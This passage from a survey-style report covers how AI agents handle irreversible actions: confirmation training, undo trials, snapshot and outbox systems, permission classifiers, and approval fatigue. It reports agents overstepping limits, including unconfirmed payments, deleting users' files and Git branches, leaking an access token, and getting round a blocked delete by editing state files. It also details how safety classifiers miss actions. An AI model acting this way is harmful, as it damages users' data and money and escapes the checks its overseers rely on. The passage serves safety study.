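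The agent must propose a destructive call and wait for the user to agree before making it. Kovalenko and Redchych trained Qwen3-4B on examples of correct behaviour with office tools such as a calendar and a mailbox. In 498 office tasks, the model made 94 destructive calls without confirmation before training and none afterwards. It also broke few rules on new kinds of office task, so it hadn't merely memorised the training tasks.

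With new tools, however, the trained versions made between 24 and 37 unconfirmed destructive calls in 547 online shop tasks, compared with seven for the untrained model. They completed more tasks overall (79% to 83%, compared with 74%), but their success rate on purchases fell from 75% to between 21% and 39% because they often paid without asking. When the simulated user objected to the wording of the answer, they sometimes paid a second time.

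One explanation is that the models had never seen the labels. The instructions told them to confirm irreversible actions, but the tool descriptions didn't state which actions were irreversible, so the models may have learned to ask before using certain tool names. Kovalenko and Redchych therefore added each tool's effect to its description and renamed the tools in a third of the office examples. Unconfirmed calls fell only from 24 to 19, and the reduction in rule violations per task was not statistically significant. The share of purchases that the model made after a confirmation rose from 32% to 50%.

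Adding training examples that taught the model to decline when no suitable tool was available raised the number of unconfirmed calls to 64. Training on pairs of good and bad responses lowered the number to five, but the model then completed only 67% of the shop tasks. Three other small models showed the same pattern as Qwen3-4B, each making one or two unconfirmed calls before training and between 6 and 45 after it.

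The experiment is a good reason to let the search program enforce the labels, although it tested confirmation rather than tree search, and larger models may generalise better. The program can compare each proposed call with the allowlist and refuse to explore "place order", whether or not the model correctly identifies what the tool does.

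## Trials of undoing actions after the fact

A program that enforces labels perfectly can still let an agent do damage if a label is wrong. Labeling an action "restorable" is a prediction that it can be undone, and the direct way to test this is to perform the action, undo it and compare the result with the original state. Such tests are rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep data over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. None of them reported how often recovery succeeded after data became corrupted.

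Waghmare and Sufi ran undo tests alongside their five-class registry. They checked whether the undo restored the original state and whether it kept changes that other people had made in the meantime. An undo can pass the first check and fail the second. The test cases were small, artificial and chosen to probe particular claims, so the counts don't show how often undoing fails in practice.

### A colleague's edit in the same file

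In the file trials, an agent edited a text file, and in some of them a colleague then edited it too. Waghmare and Sufi tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit:

- **Whole-file restore** puts back a copy saved before the edit.
- **Guarded restore** does the same, but only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit.
- **Three-way merge** compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and tries to remove only the agent's edit.

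They repeated each combination with four files that differed in character set and line endings. The results were the same for all four.

| After the agent's edit | Whole-file restore | Guarded restore | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves both edits | Removes only the agent's edit |
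| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file as it is | Leaves the file as it is |

The whole-file restore erased the colleague's work in all eight trials where there was any. An agent that compared the file only with its saved copy would have counted all eight as successes. The other two methods protect the colleague's work, but they can't always return the agent to its earlier state. If the agent's edit stays in the file, a search has to treat the edit as a commit and re-root.

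### Git commits and database rows

Waghmare and Sufi also tested six tools for Git, which records the history of a software project, and for the database SQLite. They ran 16 scenarios with two examples each, and the two examples in each scenario always gave the same result.

The registry labels the tool that makes a Git commit (a saved version of the project) as restorable, because a "soft reset" can move the history back by one commit. The reset worked for ordinary commits. When the project was in the middle of merging two lines of work, the reset restored the history and the files but lost the markers of the pending merge. Without them, Git would record the next commit as an ordinary one.

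The same command had a worse result when a contributor had added a commit after the agent's: it removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, because it went back one step from the newest commit. The contributor's file stayed on disk. A guard prevented this by first checking whether the agent's commit was still the newest and blocking the undo if it was not.

In SQLite, the agent created a table and then dropped it. If someone had added a row in between, dropping the table also deleted that row, even though the database then looked exactly as it had at the start.

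Another tool, which changes existing records, was easier to undo than its "irreversible" label in the registry suggests, provided the test program had saved the old value. The tool commits each change before it returns, so the database's rollback command could not undo it, but the program could write the saved value back. This preserved a later edit to another row, and if someone had since changed the same row, the program changed nothing.

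### Drafts in a closed browser tab

The browser trials tested whether a half-written draft comes back after someone closes the tab and reopens it. The next table gives the results.

| Type of draft | Chromium 158 | Firefox 160 | Safari 18.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text field, page saves nothing | Recovered | Recovered | Lost |
| Plain text field, page saves only the first edit | Recovered | Recovered | First edit only |
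| Plain text field, page saves every edit | Recovered | Recovered | Recovered |
| Rich-text editor, page saves nothing | Lost | Lost | Lost |

The browser itself may not have caused the difference. Chromium and Firefox ran without a visible window and reopened the tab through a programming interface, while Waghmare and Sufi operated Safari through its menus.

In all three browsers, opening the page's address again, as WebOperator does when it backtracks, recovered only what the page had saved to local storage. An agent can retype its own entries, but if it closes a tab where the user was writing a long product review, it may have no copy of the text.

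### One tool, several labels

Whether an agent can undo an action depends on what it saved beforehand, who has acted since and who has seen the result, so the same tool can need different labels at different times. A Git commit is restorable if no merge is pending and nobody has built on it. Once a colleague adds another commit, the standard undo would remove the colleague's commit instead.

A search agent therefore has to check before it acts and again just before it backtracks. A slower search gives other people more time to act between the two checks. Because the agent and the colleague always took turns, the trials don't show what happens if the colleague saves a change between the second check and the undo.

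Preparation for an undo has to come before the action because the action can destroy the information needed to reverse it. In *CoAgent* (2026), a system that coordinates several agents working on the same data, each tool has a step that saves what the undo will need, one that acts and one that reverses the action. For example, before deleting a database, the tool saves a copy of its structure and rows. *CoAgent* treats external emails and payments as unrecoverable and holds them until the agents ahead in its order have committed.

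Parallel branches can also depend on each other. Trofimov and Novikov describe one branch that reserves a meeting room and another that sends invitations naming it. If the search chooses the second branch and cancels the first one's reservation, the undo works as intended, but the guests are invited to a room that is no longer booked.

### Planarian: snapshots with a log of remote changes

Inside an isolated machine, snapshots avoid most of these problems because nobody else is working there, and they are now fast enough for tree search. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) saves only what changed since the last snapshot. It returned to an earlier state in 1.86 milliseconds on average, compared with 14.2 seconds for copying the files back, restarting the agent and replaying its actions. The replay accounted for about half of those 14.2 seconds. In tree searches on code-repair tasks,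 managing saved states took 39–51% of the total time with older methods and 1–2% with DeltaBox.

*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to data outside the machine. The system saves "statepoints", each of which combines the files and running processes in the sandbox with a position in a log of the agent's calls to outside services. The agent can roll back to a statepoint or fork it to start a separate branch from the same state.

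Many outside services can't take snapshots, so a proxy stands between the agent and the service. The prototype supports databases that use SQL. For each change, the proxy runs three steps as a single transaction:

1. It copies the data that the change will affect.
2. It carries out the change.
3. It records which rows the change affected.

To roll back, the proxy works through the log in reverse, restoring old values and deleting added rows. The system then restores the sandbox. The proxy rejects any request it can't reverse, so it also acts as an allowlist.

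If a database can't keep separate versions of its data, Planarian bars forked branches from using it, because the branches would interfere with one another. A search can then try changes to that database one after another but not in parallel. Planarian also assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent uses. In a shop's live database, a customer might correct a delivery address after the agent has changed it, and restoring the saved row could erase the correction.

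Guo and colleagues let an agent play games and return to an earlier snapshot after a failure. Within 100 steps, it scored 15 times as high in Mario as an agent without snapshots, and 1.4 times as high in Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft. A version that took snapshots but couldn't roll back scored in between, so rollback doesn't explain the whole gain. Taking snapshots may have changed the timing of the games. Games are also ideal for rollback because actions in them don't affect customers or colleagues.

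Planarian lengthened system administration tasks by 1% and software configuration and database tasks by up to 3%. In a tree search on nine administration tasks, full snapshots took ten times as long as Planarian's, but the whole search took only 9% longer with them because most of the snapshot work happened while the system was waiting for the language model. The database test measured time but not how often a rollback restored the data exactly.

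### Cordon: a shadow copy and an outbox

*Cordon*, whose commit rule appears among the formal arguments, delays most changes so that it doesn't have to undo them. File changes go into a shadow copy that the agent can read and build on, while the real folder stays unchanged. Messages and other external actions go into an outbox. When the agent finishes, the system checks the task as a whole, including which data went into each pending message. It then either applies the file changes and releases the messages, or discards both.

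Checking the whole task can reveal problems that checking each step separately can miss. In one example, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and drafts a chat message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable, but the message could disclose the key.

*Cordon*'s developers tested rollback with five scripted mistakes, for a total of 15 runs per method. They compared the system with standard Git commands.

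| Method | Median time to undo | Median differences left | Runs that could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cordon* | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git restore and reset left behind files that Git wasn't tracking. Adding the clean command removed most of them, but Git still didn't restore changed file permissions. *Cordon* does much of its work before anything goes wrong, which makes its speed advantage look larger than it is. Including the failed step and a final check, its recovery took 179 milliseconds, compared with 100 to 111 for the Git commands. To save time, its sandbox snapshots skip some folders, including the one where Git stores its history and merge markers, so it is unclear whether *Cordon* could undo a commit made during a pending merge.

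In a second test, the developers wrote 45 workflows with hidden risks, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files at once. An unprotected agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. Adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14 before the effect became final, and *Cordon* stopped all 45. The comparison favours *Cordon* because the developers built the workflows around the kind of risk it was designed to catch. *Cordon* didn't make the agent noticeably worse at ordinary work. On parts of two standard benchmarks, the success rate rose from 87.5% to 90.0% on one and stayed at 100% on the other.

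A search could draft an order on each branch, hold the drafts in an outbox, and release only the best one. But an action held in the outbox, like a blocked web request, gets no reply from the outside world.

### What a snapshot cannot recall

Neither Planarian nor *Cordon* can recall a sent email or payment. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) places payment systems, mailboxes and remote databases in an "outside world" that restoring an agent's checkpoint generally doesn't roll back.

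In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) compared holding actions back with undoing them afterward. They ran 500 trials in which an agent tried to send an email from a task that the system then cancelled. In 100 of these trials, the email came from a branch that lost to another.

| Approach | Unwanted emails sent (of 500) | From losing branches (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 500 | 100 |
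| Send at once, compensate later | 400 | 100 |
| Restore a checkpoint and replay | 200 | 0 |
| Hold until commit | 0 | 0 |
| Hold until commit, but with the email mislabelled | 300 | 100 |

Restoring a checkpoint after a failure or timeout made things worse, because the replay sent the email again. Checkpoint restoration showed zero leaks from losing branches, which is surprising because Mohammadi and colleagues argue that a snapshot can't take back what a losing branch has sent. Their explanation of the leaks that did occur covers only repeated calls, so the zero is weak evidence that checkpoints are safe for search.

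Holding an action back worked only when its label was correct. In a separate test with two to 16 branches per trial, every losing branch sent a mislabelled email, so trials with 16 branches each sent 15 unwanted emails.

Even when an agent successfully undoes an action, it may not undo what others have done in response. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of a supplier that acts on an offer before the agent withdraws it. The supplier may already have ordered materials.

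Sometimes the agent doesn't know whether there is anything to undo. If the connection fails just after it clicks "Place order", the shop may or may not have received the order. Clicking again could place a second order, and if the search continues, its tree may be out of date. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated this fault in 12 workflows with two small language models. Agents that simply repeated the call duplicated the effect in 53.3% of trials. In a later test with two commercial models, where every service could recognise a repeated request, the agents recovered in 97.2% of the trials they could complete without a fault. The remedy was a change to the services, which an agent's developer usually doesn't control.

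*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) goes further and proposes redesigning outside services for agents that explore. Services would either make changes provisional until the agent confirms them or provide a way to compensate for them. They would also give parallel agents private copies of the data. In a kettle shop built this way, an agent could place a provisional order for each kettle, read the final prices and confirm only the cheapest.

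## Evidence from deployed agents

Companies that sell agents can't wait for shops and mail services to let agents place orders or send messages provisionally. Their products let the agent read freely but require the user or a second model to check riskier actions first. Most of these agents follow a single path instead of searching a tree, so their error rates are better evidence of how well people and models recognise risky actions than of the effects of branching.

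### Where products draw the line

Planning modes separate exploration from commitment most clearly. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists a planning mode among the permission modes of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In this mode, the agent reads the code and proposes a plan, and it changes files only after the user approves the plan. Like WebChallenger's ban, this prevents the agent from trying out a change before approval.

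Claude Code can also read and act in the same session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from early 2026, describes a system that sorts actions into three tiers:

- Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run at once.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, because the user can review them with version control.
- Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks the action.

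The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output, so neither the agent's arguments nor instructions planted in that output can lead it to approve an action. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. The product asks the user to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry.

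OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, on an early browser agent, mentions confirmation prompts before critical actions. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained the next agent to ask before it completes a purchase or sends an email. On sensitive sites, such as a bank's, the agent also pauses when the user stops watching. In the kettle shop, such an agent could fill the basket by itself but would have to ask the user before clicking "Place order".

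### How often browser agents fail to ask

In 2025, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the test cases where it should have. OpenAI considers this an underestimate because the test wrongly counted many runs as failures. For financial transactions, high-stakes messages and changes to access permissions, the figure was between 99.9% and 100%.

In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, scores 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for confirmations in general. If these scores again measure how often the model asked when it should have, the miss rates were 2%, 1% and 7%. OpenAI reports no false-alarm rate, and an agent that asked before every click would get a perfect score.

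Models make more errors on harder tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of the company's models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Every task had a safe solution. The table shows the percentage of unintended outcomes with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when the model should stop and ask.

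| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The policy helped the older model far more than the newer one. Even with the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 7.4% of cases, although it had scored 0.98 on a test of asking before financial transactions. The two tests differ in difficulty and in what they count, so neither gives a general miss rate for purchases. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* in November 2026, so the Astra figures are one version old.

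Permissions can also change while an agent is working. OpenAI tested this with "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, by changing the task or the agent's permissions partway through 49 episodes. The agent responded correctly in 45, including all 17 with an explicit change of permission. An agent running a long tree search would similarly need to check whether its task or permissions had changed before returning to an old branch.

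### Anthropic's figures for auto mode

Auto mode's classifier works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, it examines the action again, reasoning step by step. Anthropic measured the errors after each stage.

| Test set | Type of error | After first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
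| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. That may be a sensible tradeoff for a product that has to get work done. A tree search could use only the first stage while exploring, since a false alarm during exploration only postpones the action, and run both stages before it commits.

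The 17% is uncertain because it corresponds to about nine of 52 actions, which is compatible with a true rate between roughly 9% and 30%. The test set also omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, since it includes only actions that an employee rejected or that someone flagged later.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, it took "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history of a branch. A search doesn't need to determine whether the user approved an action while exploring, so a classifier that judged only whether the action can be undone might have a miss rate below 17%, though Anthropic didn't test this.

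Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives newer figures. In August, auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands in a study with human testers. On synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Anthropic used some of those attacks to guide the improvements, so the 7% figure is probably slightly too low. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either test.

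About 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, contain a block. This doesn't show that the classifier does useful work without slowing legitimate tasks, as the source claims, because false alarms alone could produce that figure. At the earlier false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call, about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless calls would contain at least one block.

### Independent tests with ambiguous requests

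Outside researchers have found much higher error rates on requests that don't specify what the agent may act on. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files and branches. They counted a miss whenever auto mode approved an action outside the permitted scope, whether or not the agent could undo it.

Auto mode missed 81.0% of out-of-scope actions. More than a third of the 253 state-changing actions did not reach its classifier because they were edits inside the project folder. When the usual command for deleting files was unavailable, agents often edited the files that recorded the system's state, with much the same effect. Among the 160 actions the classifier checked, it missed 70.3% of out-of-scope actions and blocked 31.9% of in-scope ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their figures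 and Anthropic's 17% to the different tasks and see no contradiction.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same tasks in November with newer versions of three products. They then added to each request one sentence stating which objects the agent could change, and had the products judge the same recorded actions again.

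| Product | Misses, original request | False alarms, original request | Misses, scope stated | False alarms, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% (13 of 24) | 37% (19 of 52) | 8% | 2% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 93% (78 of 84) | 10% (12 of 116) | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% (28 of 35) | 31% (15 of 49) | 20% | 2% |

The samples are small, and the verdicts vary from run to run. Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three runs with the original requests. Each agent also chose its own actions, so the products checked different ones and the table isn't a fair ranking.

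The checkers had little basis for catching many of the actions they originally missed, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output. In one task, for example, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, but the answer key permits deleting only the user's own. Stating the rule reduced both misses and false alarms, as clearer definitions did in Beno's tests.

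Using a stronger model did not make up for the lack of a clear rule. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the checker, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but only because the model refused to answer in the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

Hiding tool output from the checker can also cause it to miss out-of-scope actions. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier output. In a common test procedure with ten model settings, checkers that knew the rule but couldn't see such outputs missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations, compared with 4% when they could see the outputs.

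Codex's remaining errors show how a judgment about reversibility can be misused. Its checker rates each action for user authorisation and risk. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as low authorisation and medium risk but approved 16 of them. In 15 of those approvals, it mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small. A search needs to check authorisation as well as reversibility, because being able to undo an action doesn't give the agent permission to take it.

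When the agents repeated the 128 tasks with the scope stated from the start, none proposed an out-of-scope action. This is encouraging, but each agent followed a single path. A tree search also considers less likely actions, so it could still propose some that are out of scope.

### Approval fatigue

According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The company therefore had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

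The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as we would expect from approval fatigue, the habit of approving frequent prompts without reading them. But testers who saw the command early still approved it 83% of the time, so fatigue explains only part of the low rejection rate. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because none of their own data was at risk in the test environment.

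Adding these testers to auto mode would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they rejected six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through.

Frequent prompts also lead users to turn off permission checks. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses them, and about half of active command-line users have created a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Prompting for harmless commands can therefore lead to an irreversible one running unchecked later.

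Users read plans more critically than individual permission requests, rejecting 39% of plans and 3% of requests. They probably rejected many of these plans for poor quality, not for safety. Still, the difference supports asking rarely, and about something worth reading. A user who had to approve every state change would see 50 prompts after about 30 tasks, at the rate of 1.6 state changes per run in Waghmare and Sufi's replay. A search could instead compare the kettles first and ask once, showing the chosen kettle and its total price.

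Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose the mode and may use each mode for different work, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

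### Accidents

The Decoder reported in 2026 that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases. The model tried to overwrite $HOME, a variable that normally points to the user's personal folder, and wiped the folder itself. It was running in Full Access Mode without a sandbox, so the files' safety depended on the model's judgment. OpenAI called the deletion an honest mistake and said it should not happen even in this mode.

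Two developers had earlier complained publicly that their deleted files were gone for good. Git alone may not help recover such files, because it keeps a project's history inside the project folder. If that folder is in the user's personal folder, they need a copy elsewhere. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had also scored lower than its predecessor, 0.83 compared with 0.88, on tasks where it had to avoid overwriting a user's data.

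Anthropic's internal incident log records two other kinds of loss. In one case, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches from a remote Git repository. A colleague with a local copy could restore the branches, but the agent could not restore them alone. In the other, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. The engineer could revoke the token, but the agent could not undo the disclosure. Anthropic attributes both incidents to overeager models and doesn't say which checks were active or what it recovered.

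Auto mode later prevented a potentially larger accident at the company. An agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, the units that run a computing cluster's programs. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors.

Accidents like these show that misses happen, but we can't calculate a rate from them because nobody has counted the comparable actions that went well. They also provide almost no evidence about false alarms, because an agent that needlessly refuses to delete a temporary file may annoy its user but rarely gets news coverage.

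### Leaving purchases and messages out of live tests

Researchers often avoid such accidents by excluding irreversible actions from their experiments. *PrecogUI* (Kang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a phone agent that predicts the next screen's layout before it taps. The prediction can reveal a pop-up or a blank screen in advance, but it isn't designed to show whether the user has authorised a transaction. The developers therefore excluded purchases and message sending from their autonomous tests, and they recommend that any deployed version ask the user for explicit confirmation.

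On the remaining tasks, the agent had to recover from a mistake in 12% to 19% of episodes, for example by pressing "Back" or restoring a saved state of the simulated phone. It resumed successfully in 70% to 73% of those episodes. The developers chose only reversible tasks, so these rates don't measure how well the agent would cope after an irreversible action, such as buying the wrong item.
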